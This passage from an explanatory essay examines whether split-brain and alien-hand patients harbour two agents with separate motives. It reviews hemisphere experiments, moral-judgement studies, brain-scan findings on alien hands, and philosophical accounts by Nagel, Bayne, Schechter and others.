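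A.A.'s answers come closer than L.B.'s or P.S.'s to meeting the test of equal information, since both hemispheres heard the same question and had lived through the same childhood. But Schiffer chose the bullying questions on the spot, after other questions had produced no difference, and researchers who try enough topics will eventually find one on which the two hands give different answers. A.A. had also just said aloud that he was over the bullying, and his right hand may simply have given an answer consistent with that. It would help to know how often people with intact brains answer differently with their two hands when they have mixed feelings, but the experiment included only these two patients.

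A.A.'s hemispheres also differed in feeling, which does not show that they had different goals. If the right hemisphere was more upset, one might expect it to avoid reminders of the bullies or to want an apology, but nobody tested whether it would act differently.

Schiffer also cites a study of a procedure, usually done before brain surgery, in which doctors anaesthetise one hemisphere at a time. About a quarter of 270 patients had an emotional reaction. The reactions were usually positive, and were equally common whichever hemisphere was asleep. If most people had one cheerful hemisphere and one troubled one, we might expect more of them to react, and their mood to worsen noticeably when the cheerful hemisphere was asleep.

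The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran has said in public talks that he asked each hemisphere of a split-brain patient whether it believed in God, and that one answered yes and the other no. He seems not to have published this as an experiment, so it is unclear how often he asked or whether the answers stayed the same. If both hemispheres were guessing, they would disagree half the time. Many people are also undecided about God and might answer differently from one day to the next. Even if the difference was real and lasting, it would be a difference of belief, and would become a difference of motive only if, say, one hemisphere tried to go to church and the other tried to stay at home.

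### Signs that they want the same things

In *Self recognition and social awareness in the deconnected minor hemisphere*, Sperry, Zaidel and Zaidel (1979) compared the hemispheres' reactions to a wider range of subject matter. They used Zaidel's contact lens to show two patients sets of four to nine pictures, one hemisphere at a time. Most pictures in a set were neutral and unfamiliar, but others showed the patient's own face, relatives, pets and belongings, or political, historical and religious figures and entertainers.

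The right hemisphere's choices with the hand, and the emotional reactions that went with them, showed a social, political and personal awareness roughly comparable to that of the same patient's left hemisphere. Despite years without normal speech since the surgery, the right hemisphere had not lost touch with the patient's family or with public life. This is good evidence that the two hemispheres recognised and cared about much the same people, but weaker evidence about what they would do if they had to choose between those people. Separate people can also react alike, as two sisters who grew up in one house would to pictures of their parents and the family dog.

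The hemispheres also agree about who they are. According to de Haan and colleagues, both recognise the patient's own face equally well. P.S.'s right hemisphere spelled "Paul", the name his left hemisphere used in speech. Most people are partly motivated by self-interest, so if both hemispheres identify with the same face, name and body, each will see harm to the other as harm to itself. Two agents who each thought of themselves as Paul would have far less reason to conflict than two agents with separate names and plans.

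MacKay tested his own view with his wife Valerie, using the guessing game in which J.W.'s left hand pointed up or down to correct his spoken guesses. MacKay distinguished the executive level, at which a person pursues a goal, from the supervisory level, at which the person decides which goals are worth pursuing. A driver steers around a pothole at the executive level and considers whether the trip is worth the petrol at the supervisory level. Sperry had written of "two free wills" in one skull, and the MacKays expected that, if he was right, each hemisphere would sometimes set its own priorities as well as exchange messages with the other.

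In 1982 they reported that J.W.'s hemispheres could exchange information and even instructions, and that he showed no sign of two independent sources of initiative. That fits MacKay's theory, but the game was unlikely to produce a conflict, because the experimenters had set the goal and the hemispheres could reach it only by cooperating. Two people with very different ambitions could play the same game without revealing the difference.

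### Why their wants might stay alike

The simplest explanation is that the hemispheres learned together, before the operation, which people, foods and pastimes were worth having. LeDoux and colleagues say that, given this history, it isn't surprising that P.S.'s hemispheres largely agreed. If only this shared past kept the hemispheres aligned, their wants should slowly diverge after surgery as they have different experiences. L.B. had his operation in the 1960s, and some thirty years later Schiffer found differences in how his hemispheres rated his feelings. Nobody had given him the same test soon after surgery, so we can't tell whether those differences had grown.

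Sharing a body would limit how far the hemispheres' desires could drift apart. If the left hemisphere offends the boss, both lose their income, and if either one overeats, both feel sick. A hemisphere that wanted something the other didn't could rarely get it alone, and because each can influence both arms, it might never learn to try.

The third explanation, from MacKay, is that both hemispheres depend on the same structures below the cortex for their basic drives and moods. He points out that moods and desires seem to be most closely linked with physical changes in and around the hypothalamus. In his account, even damage to the frontal lobes does not stop people from having priorities, though it makes them worse at weighing and changing them.

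A common source of drives would explain why both hemispheres want to eat when the body is hungry, but it would not by itself make them want the same food. Trevarthen taught the two hemispheres of his monkeys opposite rules using the same food pellets as rewards. Those rules were only means to a pellet, but people acquire many lasting tastes by associating things with rewards, and two human hemispheres could in principle acquire different tastes in this way.

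Most of the structures below the cortex are also paired, so they are not a single undivided controller. Schechter gives the example of the caudate nucleus, which helps the brain learn from rewards and has a left and a right half. The two halves may work closely together, but only experiments could show that. Schechter's book discusses unified emotion as an objection to her view that split-brain patients have two minds, but she does not think it defeats that view.

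All three explanations are compatible with two agents. A shared past, body and source of drives would give two agents similar aims, just as they would give a single agent consistent ones. To distinguish two agents from one, researchers would need to find out whether each hemisphere evaluates things for itself, even when both reach the same result.

### Judging by the outcome

Cutting the callosum may also change how patients judge other people's actions. In *Abnormal Moral Reasoning in Complete and Partial Callosotomy Patients*, Miller, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2010) read six patients short stories in which someone's action turned out well or badly, and asked them for a moral judgement. Three of the patients, including J.W., had complete cuts, and three had partial cuts that spared the back of the callosum. The researchers compared them with 22 people without neurological disorders.

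The stories varied two things separately, what the person believed and what actually happened. For example, a woman might put white powder in a friend's coffee:

| She thinks it is | It really is | Judged by her belief | Judged by the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | Sugar | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Sugar | Poison | Acceptable | Wrong |
| Poison | Sugar | Wrong | Acceptable |
| Poison | Poison | Wrong | Wrong |

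The second and third rows are the informative ones. Most adults excuse an honest mistake and condemn a failed poisoning attempt. According to Miller and colleagues, all six patients judged mainly by the outcome and disregarded what the person believed.

The proposed explanation is that the left hemisphere made these judgements without full access to the right temporoparietal junction, an area near the back of the right hemisphere that seems to help people work out what others believe. The patients gave their judgements aloud, so the left hemisphere was probably producing them.

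This result seems to conflict with MacKay's claim that surgery leaves the boss's criteria unchanged. Most people's moral judgments depend heavily on whether someone meant to do harm, and these patients' answers seem to have depended on it much less after surgery. But the cause may again be missing information. If the left hemisphere couldn't work out what the woman believed, it could judge only by the outcome, even if it cared about intentions as much as before. In that case, telling the patient plainly what she believed, or asking him to repeat it before he judged her, might restore the usual answer.

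The study also did not collect a separate judgement from the right hemisphere. If a patient reliably condemned the accidental poisoner aloud while his left hand pointed to "acceptable", the hemispheres would be making different moral judgements of the same story. That would be much closer to a difference in motive than anything the study reported.

There are two further reasons for caution. The comparison group did not have epilepsy, so the illness or its treatment may account for some of the difference. Partial cuts also changed moral judgement as much as complete ones did, which Miller and colleagues take to mean that normal moral judgement needs full integration between the hemispheres. BT passed every bedside test with only a centimetre of splenium, but those tests covered touch, vision, naming and movement, and a patient might pass them and still be unable to combine everything that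 goes into a moral judgement.

### Reading two silent choices

The silent-choice experiment that de Haan and colleagues proposed in 2020 could test more directly whether each hemisphere evaluates for itself. Researchers have used a similar method to communicate with patients in a vegetative state, who cannot speak or move but may be able to imagine something when asked.

The experimenters would first have to scan the patient's brain while he formed images they specified, to train a computer to recognize each image from each hemisphere's activity. Then he would choose the images himself, and they would count how often the computer's readings from the two hemispheres matched. De Haan and colleagues think the right hemisphere can follow instructions this complicated, including instructions about mental imagery.

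Errors in reading the scans would make the result harder to interpret. Suppose the computer identified the chosen option 70% of the time in each hemisphere, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other three. If a single agent made every choice, both readings would be correct on 49% of trials and would agree on the same wrong option on another 3%, so they would match on about 21 trials instead of all 40. If two agents chose independently, with no favourites, the readings would match on about 10. That difference is large enough to detect, but it would shrink quickly if the computer were less accurate.

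A right hemisphere that ignored the task would also produce about 10 matches in 40, because the computer would be reading noise. So the researchers would have to show that each hemisphere formed the images, at least on trials with instructions. Even then, the right hemisphere might follow instructions but leave the free choices to the left.

The proposed choice is also arbitrary, like picking a number, so the two hemispheres could repeatedly choose differently and still agree about everything that mattered to them. To test motives, the options would have to be things the patient cared about, such as four ways of spending a free Sunday, and both hemispheres would need to know all four. If for months the right hemisphere kept choosing the races while the left kept choosing a day at home, it would be very hard to explain the difference as missing information or a passing mood.

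This experiment was only a proposal in 2020, and apparently nobody has run it yet. The Bielefeld studies since then have measured perception, touch, control of the hands and synchrony between the hemispheres, but not free choice.

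## What does a hand that acts against its owner show?

An alien hand usually moves without instructions, unlike the hemispheres in most split-brain experiments, and it sometimes undoes what its owner is doing. If the hemispheres can have separate aims, alien hands are one of the first places to look for them.

### Hands at cross purposes

Neurologists described such hands before any surgeon had cut a human corpus callosum. In 1908 Kurt Goldstein reported on a woman who complained that her left hand had a will of its own and had tried to choke her, so she had to defend herself with her right. An autopsy found that strokes had damaged her right hemisphere and corpus callosum, according to *57-year-old Female with Unusual Left-arm Movements*, a clinical case report that retells the story.

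Andrew Akelaitis, who had found early callosotomy patients almost unaffected in daily life, also recorded exceptions. In 1944 he used the term "diagonistic dyspraxia" for patients in whom one hand did what they intended while the other did the reverse, for instance undressing them as they dressed. Mark's review *Alien Hand* (2025) describes two of his patients. One was trying to buy bread and kept picking it up and putting it down. The other felt compelled to contradict everything her mother said to her.

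A burst blood vessel can have the same effect. A patient known as MS was 48 when an aneurysm destroyed the middle of her callosum and spared the two ends. In the following months, when she opened her wardrobe with one hand to choose clothes, the other hand would shut it. When researchers tested her two and a half years later for *Interlimb Transfer of Reach Adaptation Does Not Require an Intact Corpus Callosum*, the conflicts had mostly stopped, though they occasionally came back under stress.

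Other alien hands interfere with what their owner is doing without doing the exact opposite. Mark mentions a man who was shaving with one hand while the other unzipped his jacket, and a driver who steered safely with one hand while the other pulled erratically at the wheel.

Few people with damage to the callosum develop an alien hand. In one series that Mark cites, five of 157 people with strokes in the callosum (about 3%) had one. In another, three of 15 callosotomy patients had one that persisted, and others may have had one briefly. After a sudden injury, the symptoms typically appear within days or weeks and fade in less than a year. One patient recovered within hours, and a few have had symptoms for years.

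Surgeons cannot easily predict which patients will be affected. Taylor and Forsyth (2016), in *Heterogeneity of trans-callosal structural connectivity and effects on resting state subnetwork integrity*, simulated the operation on brain scans of five healthy adults. The areas of cortex that the callosum connected varied a good deal between people, so the same cut could have quite different effects.

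### Three kinds of alien hand

"Alien hand" is still the usual term for two different complaints, though researchers disagree about the name. In 1972 the French researchers Brion and Jedynak described patients with tumours who did not recognise one of their hands as their own when they held it in the other, out of sight. Another of their patients wrote gibberish with his left hand and felt that someone else was writing it. They called both "the sign of the foreign hand". In 1991 Sergio Della Sala and colleagues proposed "anarchic hand" for the more common complaint, in which patients accept that the hand is theirs but say they are not the ones moving it. Only the anarchic kind bears on agency, since a person can fail to recognise a hand that is lying still.

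Clinicians also distinguish three forms by where the damage is. The table combines Mark's descriptions with reports from *When the diagnosis is in the patient’s hand* and *Unraveling the mystery of alien hand syndrome* on which hand each form affects.

| Form | Usual damage | Hand usually affected in right-handers | Typical movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | Inner surface of the frontal lobe, including the supplementary motor area, which helps to start self-chosen movements | Right | Gropes for nearby objects, grips them and cannot let go |
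| Callosal | Corpus callosum or the cortex beside it | Left | Opposes or interferes with the other hand |
| Posterior | Parietal lobe, thalamus or nearby areas at the back of the brain | Left | Drifts upwards or reaches clumsily, with poor feeling in the arm |

The three callosotomy patients with a persistent alien hand don't fit the table neatly. All were left-handed, and the alien hand was their dominant left hand. Language involved both their hemispheres but depended more on the left. So handedness may matter less than which hemisphere language depends on more. Mark suggests that the left hemisphere's language system normally helps to restrain the right hemisphere's control of the left hand.

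Some patients have more than one form of alien hand syndrome. *Good Prognosis of Mixed Alien Hand Syndrome by Verbal-Cue Rehabilitation Exercise* describes a 57-year-old woman whose right hand could not let go of a comb or of the examiner's hand, while her left hand interfered when she combed her hair or ate. If every unruly hand had its own agent, she would have had three agents in one brain, counting herself, which is hard to believe.

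### Habits without a brake

In everyone, seeing a cup within reach prepares the movements for picking it up, because people have picked up thousands of cups. According to the main explanation for the frontal form, areas on the inner surface of the frontal lobe hold back prepared movements that don't serve what the person is doing, so people usually leave the cup alone unless they want a drink. When a stroke damages these areas, they no longer restrain the parietal cortex on the same side, which helps to explore nearby space, and the opposite hand grabs whatever is close.

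Related disorders, in which objects and events seem to control what people do, support this explanation. Mark lists patients who compulsively use any tool within reach, copy other people's gestures, read aloud any text in front of them, or obey instructions that a doctor gives to the patient in the next bed. These patients have not reported that someone else is in control, although nobody has asked them systematically.

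In the callosal form, the missing restraint would come from the other hemisphere. The left hemisphere forms a plan but can no longer suppress competing movements that the right hemisphere prepares. In several patients, the left hand carried out an instruction meant for the right hand before the right hand could begin. To Mark, this suggests that the right hemisphere is prone to fast, impulsive reactions.

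This explains unwanted movements better than opposite ones. Perhaps a half-finished action is itself a trigger, since people are used to closing open doors. But that would not obviously explain why a hand would slap or choke its owner, and Mark lists both opposition and self-injury as unexplained. The posterior form is no easier to explain. A hand with poor feeling might well drift, but one woman's hand also pinched her other arm and knocked off her glasses.

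### What happens in the brain when the hand moves

*Alien Hand Syndrome* (Schaefer, Heinze and Galazky, 2010) reports brain scans of a 75-year-old man, WH, who probably had corticobasal degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys parts of the cortex and the structures beneath it. His left hand grabbed his face, and when he tried to free himself with his right hand, the left gripped harder and scratched him. At night he covered his left arm and kept the bedside lamp on.

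The researchers needed unwanted movements that they could produce on demand. When they nudged WH's left hand, it immediately pushed back, while his right hand did nothing. In the scanner, an experimenter nudged one hand every two seconds in 16-second blocks, with eight blocks per hand. In a second experiment, WH deliberately bent and straightened each hand.

When the left hand pushed back, activity rose in several areas involved in ordinary movement, including the primary motor cortex (z = 4.07, where z measures how far a signal stands out from the noise) and the premotor cortex (3.99). It also rose in the precuneus (6.56), which other studies have linked to the sense of controlling one's actions, and in the right inferior frontal gyrus (6.26), which helps people stop a movement. Deliberate movements of the left hand also involved the motor cortex and the precuneus, but not the inferior frontal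 gyrus. Schaefer and colleagues suggest that WH was trying and failing to hold the hand back.

That interpretation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other explanations. The researchers compared nudging a hand that moved with nudging a hand that stayed still, and compared deliberate movements with rest. They never compared unwanted and deliberate movements directly. A small push in response to a nudge is also very different from closing a wardrobe.

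In an earlier scan, François Assal and colleagues (2007) studied a patient with an alien hand after a stroke in the parietal lobe. According to *A Critical Review of Alien Limb-Related Phenomena*, the unwanted movements were writhing of the fingers and activated only the primary motor cortex, as if it had become disconnected from the areas that plan movements. Schaefer and colleagues cite the same study as showing activity in the inferior frontal gyrus during unwanted movements, which is hard to reconcile with that description. Two patients with different diseases and different movements are too few to establish a pattern, and neither scan could show whether the movements came from a released habit or a second agent's choice, because both would need the motor cortex.

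### Losing the will and losing the feeling of authorship

In *Lesion network localization of free will*, Darby, Joutsa and colleagues (2018) collected published stroke scans from many more patients. They compared 50 people who had an alien limb with 28 who had akinetic mutism or a milder version of it, in which people hardly move or speak although they are not paralysed. The first group had lost the feeling that they were causing their movements, and the second had lost the will to move.

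The strokes in each group were in many different places. Among people with an alien limb, 36% of the strokes were in the parietal lobes, 24% in the inner frontal cortex, 22% in the callosum and 8% in the thalamus. The researchers used lesion network mapping to look for something these places had in common. They used resting scans of 1,000 healthy people to find the areas whose activity normally rises and falls with activity at the site of each stroke. For 45 of the 50 alien-limb strokes, those areas included the precuneus. For all 28 of the other strokes, they included the anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobe that is involved in motivation.

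Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) have since challenged the method in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*. They argue that it amounts to adding up rows from one fixed table of connections, so almost any set of lesions gives a similar map. When they moved the alien-limb lesions to random places 1,000 times, the resulting maps typically had a correlation with the original of 0.75 with one way of shuffling and 0.84 with another, where 1 would mean identical maps.

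In *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026), Michael Fox, who worked on the 2018 study, and his colleague Shan Siddiqi defend the method, saying that proper studies also test whether a map is specific to its condition. Aaron Boes, who also helped develop the method, told The Transmitter that well-matched comparison groups can deal with the problem. Van den Heuvel doubts that extra tests can solve it.

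Darby and colleagues also compared the alien-limb strokes with 39 that had caused hemichorea, in which one side of the body jerks involuntarily but patients still feel responsible for the movements. The alien-limb strokes were more strongly connected to the precuneus. This comparison is better evidence than the 45 out of 50, which random lesions might nearly have matched. Using a different technique, Taylor and Forsyth also found in simulations that a network including the precuneus depended heavily on the callosum.

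Even if the precuneus result holds up, it concerns how the movement feels to the patient, not what produced it. Darby and colleagues point out that a person who disowns an involuntary movement may be right, and that the people with hemichorea, who feel responsible for movements they cannot control, may be the ones with a disturbed sense of agency.

### Is there someone else moving the hand?

Mark describes two readings of the callosal form. On the first, the injury leaves two units that compete for control of the body, each able to perceive, plan and direct movement. The hand that shuts the wardrobe would then be carrying out the right hemisphere's intention. On the second, which he finds more likely, the right hemisphere reacts reflexively to what the left has started, without considering what the patient needs.

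The tests for a second agent mostly support the second reading. An alien hand easily passes the test of open conflict, but that test is the easiest of the five to misread. The results on information sharing are mixed. After a complete callosotomy the hemispheres share little detailed information, yet most patients have no lasting alien hand. Patients with the frontal form can have an alien hand even when much of the callosum is intact.

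Conflict between the hands is even more clearly separate from disconnection in the case of AM, who was born without a corpus callosum. AM's hands began to act at cross purposes only after status epilepticus, a prolonged seizure, and the problem disappeared over the next two years. *Alien Hand, Restless Brain* compares AM's scans with those of 16 healthy people. During the conflict, communication was disrupted between the hemispheres and within the right one, especially in networks that help to direct attention and control behaviour. A temporary failure of control seems a simpler explanation than the two-agent reading, on which AM's brain would have gone from one agent to two and back again.

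Opposition is also weak evidence that each hemisphere chooses independently, because a hand that always does the reverse of the other depends on it as completely as one that always copies it. Two independent agents would sometimes want the same thing and often want unrelated things. The man whose hand unzipped his jacket while he shaved is a better candidate for independent choice than MS, although unzipping a jacket is also a well-practised habit.

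The right hemisphere may also interfere only because it lacks information about what the left is doing. *Diagonistic Apraxia* describes a woman whose left hand acted against her will until she told it aloud to stop. Her right hemisphere could hear the instruction even if no signal had reached it through the callosum, which was damaged along its whole length. It is not obvious why the instruction would have worked if that hemisphere had been determined to oppose her.

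The remaining test is whether the parts think of themselves as distinct. Patients with an alien hand often say that something else controls it, and some talk to it. But this is the speaking patient's view, and none of these cases includes a report from the hand itself, such as a left hand spelling out a different name.

These points don't rule out a second agent, because agents also act on impulse. A toddler who slams a door because her brother opened it is still an agent, and a right hemisphere could be an agent with poor self-control. The question is whether an alien hand ever does anything that requires more than an impulse.

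### Does the hand ever hold to a plan?

The longest sequences of opposed action come from a man with Marchiafava-Bignami disease, which destroys the insulation around fibres of the callosum. In *Simultaneously Cooperative, but Serially Antagonistic*, Hirayama, Tachibana and colleagues (2008) report that his hands took turns leading opposed actions, rather than fighting each other directly. When someone told him to do something that needed two hands, his right hand started and his left hand helped. Once he had finished, his left hand began to undo the result and his right hand helped. Then the original action started again, and the cycle continued until someone restrained him.

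Hirayama and colleagues think that the damaged part of his callosum let the hemispheres come into conflict, while the surviving part allowed his hands to cooperate. The pattern seems to count against two agents taking turns controlling his whole body. The cycle happened only with some two-handed actions, and only when he was following an instruction or copying someone. It did not affect actions he started himself, which a rival with its own aims would have had the most reason to disrupt. Nor did the sequence accomplish anything, though it lasted a long time.

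WH's struggle with his own face looks more like a sustained purpose, because the hand held on harder when he resisted. But the same hand pushed back whenever an experimenter nudged it, so the tighter grip may have been the same reaction to being pulled. Many patients also report alien hands that slap, grope or choke them while they are asleep or falling asleep. These attacks can happen night after night, but repetition alone doesn't show a plan, since snoring also recurs without one.

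MS's wardrobe suggests a way to test for a second agent. A second agent that wanted the door shut should shut it even if someone else had left it open and her other hand was idle. If the door jammed, it should try something else, such as pushing with the elbow, and it might return to the task after an interruption. A released habit would depend on its trigger and would probably stop when the trigger was gone. Nobody seems to have run this kind of test on an alien hand, and no published case clearly passes it.

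### Whose action is it?

Donald Davidson held in 1971 that a person is the agent of an event if what she did was intentional under some description. For example, if she deliberately empties a cup of coffee that she thinks is tea, spilling the coffee is her action because she meant to empty the cup. By this account, MS did not shut the wardrobe, because shutting it carried out no intention of hers. It was an action only if something else in her brain had such an intention.

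Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that a movement is an action only when the person guides it, and that serving a purpose is not enough. A person's pupils widen in the dark, which is useful, but a mechanism in her body controls this without her guidance. An alien hand's movements are far more complicated, but they too can serve a purpose without the person guiding them. On Frankfurt's account, the movement is nobody's action if the released-habit reading is right. If the two-agent reading is right, it is the action of whoever is guiding the hand.

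A third possibility is that the patient is acting but doesn't feel that she is. People often act from habit without deciding to, as when a commuter drives to the office on a Saturday, and they usually accept afterwards that they did it. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie (2007) compared anarchic hands with the compulsive use of nearby tools. In both conditions, objects trigger actions that patients fail to hold back, but the two groups experience those actions very differently. So whether a patient disowns a movement is a poor guide to whether it was her own action.

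The answer matters most when the hand does something to another person. Mark lists patients whose hands lifted a stranger's skirt or touched a woman's breasts, and who were embarrassed and said they had not intended it. If the movement was a released habit, nobody did anything wrong, but if a second agent chose it, the patient was apologising for someone else's act.

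## How many agents are there in a split brain?

Whether MS shut her own wardrobe depends on how many agents share her brain. Experiments have not settled how many agents there are even in split-brain patients, whom researchers have tested far more thoroughly, so philosophers have tried to settle it by argument. Most of them count minds or subjects of experience. A mind in their sense usually has experiences and acts on goals, but an argument that a patient has two streams of experience may not show how many agents there are.

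### Nagel's five options

The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1971), in *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, began with the ordinary assumption that minds come in whole numbers. If this holds for split-brain patients, each of them must have a definite number of minds. Nagel considered five answers and rejected them all. The table follows the summary of these answers in Salisbury's *The Unity of Consciousness and the First-Person Perspective* (2023).

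| Proposed count | Why Nagel rejects it |
|---|---|
| One mind, in the left hemisphere; the right hemisphere is not conscious | There is no good reason to deny that the right hemisphere has experiences |
| One mind, in the left hemisphere; the right has experiences that belong to no mind | The right hemisphere's abilities hang together too well for that |
| Two minds, only one of which can talk | Patients are too well integrated in daily life |
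| One mind that draws on both hemispheres and has oddly disconnected contents | A single mind should be able to notice how its own experiences relate |
| One mind in ordinary life, two during experiments | Minds do not pop in and out of existence because it suits a theory |

Few philosophers now think the mind is only in the left hemisphere. Salisbury points out that people who have lost the left hemisphere are still conscious. Tim Bayne's *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* adds that if consciousness required speech, babies and many people with brain damage would not be conscious.

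The idea of one mind with disconnected contents is harder to dismiss, but it faces an objection. Suppose an experimenter flashes "key-ring", with "key" on the left and "ring" on the right. The patient says she saw "ring", while her left hand picks out a picture of a key and ignores pictures of a ring and a key-ring. If one mind had experienced both words, it should have been able to notice that there were two. Pinto's model of one agent with split perception is a recent version of this idea and faces the same objection.

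Nagel concluded that a split-brain patient has no whole number of minds, not merely that the number is hard to discover. A crowd, by contrast, has a definite number of people even if nobody counts them. Nagel also thought that people could hardly give up the assumption that there must be a definite number of minds, because they try to understand a patient by imagining being her, and they can do that only as one mind or as each of two.

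Nagel's argument by elimination works only if he was right to reject every other answer. Most later philosophers have tried to defend one of the answers he rejected.

### Two minds before the operation

Roland Puccetti agreed that split-brain patients have two minds, but argued in *The Case for Mental Duality* (1981) that split-brain surgery does not create the second one, because everyone has two from the start. People can lose either hemisphere and remain conscious. If a surgeon removes the left hemisphere and a mind remains in the right, that mind was presumably there already, since removing tissue from one side seems unlikely to create a mind on the other. The same reasoning applies if the surgeon removes the right hemisphere.

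If Puccetti is right that both minds exist before the surgery, nobody has to explain how surgery creates a new mind. It also makes sense that patients feel unchanged, since each mind carries on much as before. But Puccetti's argument has the same gap as Wigan's in 1844, and it also proves too much. A person can lose a small piece of cortex almost anywhere and stay conscious. By Puccetti's reasoning, the rest of the cortex was already a mind before the loss. Since there are countless small pieces someone could lose, everyone would have countless overlapping minds.

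Some philosophers argue that we should not count two minds in a split brain, because that would mean there are two minds in everybody. Schechter denies that two minds in a split brain would imply two in an intact one. In her view, the number of minds depends on how mental states interact, and the corpus callosum allows interactions in an intact brain that the operation ends.

### One mind, except in the laboratory

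Charles Marks defended a version of Nagel's last option in 1981. He held that a split-brain patient has one mind, and that her consciousness divides only in experiments that give the hemispheres different information. Michael Tye later defended a similar position. This view fits both patients' divided answers in the laboratory and their ordinary behaviour at home.

Nagel thought this was too convenient. Bayne objects more precisely that the structure of a person's experience presumably depends on her brain, and a patient's brain has the same connections in a laboratory as at home. Marks could reply that the demands of the experiment change the patient's brain activity. But difficult tasks don't normally split other people's consciousness, so it is unclear why they should split a patient's.

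Scans of the Bielefeld patients watching a film slightly support Marks's view, because they show that shared input can change how the hemispheres behave together without any change in the wiring. But two separate minds could have produced the same result.

His view gives little reason to count two agents even in the laboratory, because a second stream of experience that lasted only as long as a trial would hardly have time to acquire goals of its own.

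### Taking turns

Bayne proposes that a patient's consciousness is unified at every moment, but that shifts of attention move it between the hemispheres. The patient who sees "key-ring" may be conscious of "key" at one moment and of "ring" at the next, but never of both together.

He took the idea from Jerre Levy, who ran the experiments with joined half-faces. She and her colleagues at first concluded that each hemisphere had perceived a face. Levy later changed her mind because, when a patient chose one face, nothing in the patient's words or expression suggested that the other hemisphere had seen a different one.

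Other experiments fit the proposal. In 1973 Teng and Sperry showed six patients letters or digits. The patients could report items on either side alone, but often missed those on one side when items appeared on both at once. In 1994 Pashler and colleagues concluded that even after a commissurotomy the hemispheres seem unable to select movements "independently and simultaneously". If the hemispheres are two agents who can never decide at the same time, they are less independent than two people normally are.

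Something similar can happen in healthy people. Milner and Dunne (1977) showed volunteers faces made from halves of two different faces for a tenth of a second, with a white strip hiding the join. The volunteers often failed to notice the mismatch and reported one complete face. They tended to choose the face on the right when answering aloud and the one on the left when answering with the left hand. Bayne thinks visual experience may sometimes switch between hemispheres in an intact brain too.

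The switch model is harder to reconcile with signs that both hemispheres are active at once, such as Sperry's patients shaking their heads at their own wrong spoken answers, or the patients who seemed to search both sides of a display at the same time. Bayne could reply that consciousness switched just after the wrong answer, and that one of the two searches was unconscious. Both replies are possible, but they make the model hard to test.

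Salisbury objects that nothing in biology suggests that only one hemisphere can be conscious at a time. Bayne relies on systems below the cortex that the operation doesn't cut and that probably help keep the cortex conscious. But in an intact brain those systems support both hemispheres together, so Bayne needs to explain why cutting the callosum would make them support only one at a time.

Patients also rarely report sudden changes in what they see. Bayne suggests that switches may be uncommon outside the laboratory because the left hemisphere is usually dominant. He adds that people with brain damage often fail to notice how their experience has changed. As an example, he cites a study in which Bisiach and Luzzatti asked patients with unilateral neglect, who ignore one side of space, to imagine standing in Milan's Piazza del Duomo with their backs to the cathedral. The patients left out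 the buildings on their left. When they then imagined facing the cathedral from the other end of the square, they named the missing buildings and left out the ones they had just described. They did not seem bothered by the contradiction. DDC may have failed in a similar way when he was confident that he could compare shapes across the centre of the screen but was actually guessing.

Even if Bayne is right about consciousness, he leaves the number of agents open. One agent could use whichever hemisphere suited the task, or two agents could take turns. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to find out whether the goals change when one hemisphere takes over from the other.

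### Two thinkers who make one person

Schechter describes the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true:

- A split-brain patient has two minds.
- A split-brain patient is one person.
- Each person has exactly one mind.

Most philosophers reject one of the first two claims, but Schechter rejects the last, at least for split-brain patients. In her account, two thinkers, R and L, share one body and together make up one person. She counts each as a subject of experience and an agent that acts on its own intentions.

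Salisbury argues that there are two subjects in a split-brain patient. Some of the patient's experiences arise in the right hemisphere and others in the left. Those within a hemisphere are unified with one another, but not with those in the other hemisphere, so there are two perspectives. She holds that each perspective belongs to one subject and that each subject has exactly one perspective.

Salisbury questions the claim that a subject has exactly one perspective, because the dispute is partly about whether a single subject's perspective can be divided. She also doubts that the division is complete. The hemispheres might share an experience that something is there, even if they don't share an experience of what it is. The Amsterdam patients could detect a shape on either side and report it by any means, which suggests that this doubt should be taken seriously.

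Schechter's case for two thinkers relies on a difference between direct and indirect interaction. A person's belief that it is raining and her wish to stay dry combine directly, and she picks up an umbrella. When one person has the belief and another has the wish, the first has to convey the belief, for example by mentioning the rain or shaking out a wet coat. Schechter argues that mental states in a patient's two hemispheres interact mostly in this indirect way. In one example of cross-cueing, an experimenter flashes "cat" on the left and asks the patient to say the word. The patient may trace the letters on the back of his right hand with a finger of his left, so that the left hemisphere can feel them.

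She thinks her account applies to at least four well-studied patients, including P.S., J.W. and L.B., and probably to a fifth. The fourth is a woman known as P.O.V. or V.P., whose daily life was much less ordinary than most patients'. Researchers reported in 1985 that dressing took her one or two hours and shopping up to three. She would open the wardrobe knowing what she wanted to wear, reach for it with her right hand, and find that her left hand had taken something else. She couldn't make the left hand put it down and had to call her daughter.

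P.O.V.'s hemispheres may have wanted to wear different things, or the hand may have grabbed whatever was nearest, as many alien hands do. The reports describe the hand taking "something different", which could mean a favourite dress or whatever was on the next hanger. If the hand had regularly chosen the same kind of clothes, that would be much better evidence of a second agent.

Structures below the cortex still join the hemispheres, which is an obvious objection to counting two thinkers. Schechter accepts that some direct interaction remains, so R and L are not completely separate. But she denies that it is extensive, or that it is the main reason patients behave as one. She attributes much of that unity to R and L sharing a body and to cues like those from the traced letters.

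Schechter says that R and L are not two people, as two thinkers ordinarily would be, because neither recognises the other's existence, both identify with the same human being, and neither can tell itself apart from the other. Being a person involves taking part in practices such as promising and blaming, which require being able to think of oneself as someone distinct. R and L can think of themselves this way only as the whole patient. When the patient's left hand unbuttons a shirt that the right hand is buttoning, the speaking patient apologises or complains as the owner of both hands.

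This explains why the patient's family still sees her as one person. But it also makes personhood depend partly on ignorance. Schechter's reasoning suggests that if someone taught a patient's right hemisphere to think of itself as separate, she could become two people without any further change to her brain's connections.

### When experiences overlap

Bayne and Schechter both assume that experiences divide into separate streams. The philosopher Michael Lockwood proposed in 1989 that they may not. On his partial unity model, a patient has three experiences at the same time, A, B and C. She feels A together with C, and B together with C, but not A together with B. In the key-ring experiment, A might be the sight of "key", B the sight of "ring", and C a feeling of embarrassment that reaches both hemispheres through the brainstem.

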